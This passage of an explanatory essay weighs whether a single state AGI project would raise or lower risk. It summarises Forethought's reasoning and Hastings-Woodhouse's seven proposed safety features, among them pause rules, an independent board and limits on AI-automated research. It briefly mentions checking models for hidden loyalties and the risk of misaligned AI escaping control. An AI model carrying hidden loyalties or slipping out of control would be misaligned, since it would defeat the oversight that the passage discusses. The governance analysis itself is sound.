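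The head of a private company could attempt some of this too, and the concentration of frontier AI in a handful of companies is already a concern. But a company's chief executive does not command an army. When there are several laboratories, they can examine one another's models for hidden loyalties, and the government can enforce the law against all of them. In a single state project, the people who would normally investigate might work for the people under suspicion.

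Anthropic's refusal to allow domestic surveillance was a weak check of this kind, because the Pentagon could look for another supplier and a company can change its mind at any time. But a state laboratory's managers would have even less freedom to refuse, unless Congress wrote the limits into law.

Forethought admits its conclusion is very uncertain. It depends partly on a judgement that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, which is lower than many other researchers would estimate. Suppose a single project would reduce this risk by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the original risk of catastrophe is 10%, the project prevents 2 points of risk and adds 5, so it does more harm than good. If the original risk is 50%, it prevents 10 points and adds 5, so it does more good than harm.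 People who agree on how a state project would change these risks could therefore still disagree about whether to build one, because they have different estimates of the original risk.

How projects are designed could also matter more than how many there are. For example, the state project might only train and safety-test the basic models, then let many private companies adapt and sell them. This would spread access more widely while keeping the most dangerous stage in one place. But the companies would depend on the project's permission, and Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

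### Seven safety features for a state project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should create such a project, but suggests seven features to make one less dangerous. Many come from practices in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Interviews with experts in AI safety and governance informed the choice of features. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how many interviews there were or how the answers led to the final list, so it's best to treat the features as informed suggestions.

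| Feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Staff report on a fixed schedule, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a dangerous ability appears |
| Rules for pausing | Work stops at agreed danger levels and resumes only after staff make a convincing case that it is safe |
| Independent board | Technical experts with powers from Congress approve or forbid major steps |
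| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks whether staff follow the safety rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks rival countries and prepares for emergencies |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how far and how fast AI may take over the work of improving AI |

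Any technical worker, even a junior one, could have a training run stopped if they suspected an immediate danger, much as a worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would have the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt. Before a model moved to the next stage, such as helping with the project's own research, the board would have to approve the safety case by more than a simple majority.

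News of a danger would also have to reach leaders quickly. In 1959 the United States set up a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, which within a year cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for alarming discoveries about AI. Workers who disagreed with their managers could have someone else present their case anonymously, because fear of punishment has discouraged people elsewhere in government from using channels for dissent.

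The intelligence office would be separate from the people building AI so that they couldn't exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The US Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles in 1961 illustrate this risk. The office would also plan for a coup by people inside the project, but Hastings-Woodhouse otherwise leaves the concentration of power for others to study. These features would therefore help more against loss of control than against concentration of power, which worries Forethought most.

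If AI automated the project's research and made it 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. The project would have to hire many more reviewers, trust AI to do some of the reviewing, or slow the research down. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a firm limit on the speed-up. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model much more capable than today's is safe, so a board that took its job seriously would probably have to stop the work for long periods.

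A government that had created the project to beat China might not tolerate a board that paused the work. It could appoint a more compliant board, or Congress could change the law. Unlike NASA's safety staff, the board would have its own legal powers, but it would still need to keep the support of politicians who might see every pause as helping a rival.

Most of these features don't depend on state ownership. Congress could require private companies to protect staff who report dangers, submit to audits and stop work at agreed danger levels. Belfield describes how a government could make companies prove that a large training run was safe before it began, while inspectors checked how data centres used their chips. A company that refused would lose the right to accumulate the most advanced chips. If these rules applied to every company in the country, none would fall behind a domestic rival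 by obeying them, which is the main advantage Hastings-Woodhouse sees in a single project.

Regulation would also leave companies and the government able to criticise each other and take each other to court. It would need inspectors who understood the models and could resist pressure from the industry, and, like nationalisation, it would not stop China. The American government could seek powers to regulate AI companies without buying shares in them, but in its June 2026 order it rejected even a licensing requirement for new models.
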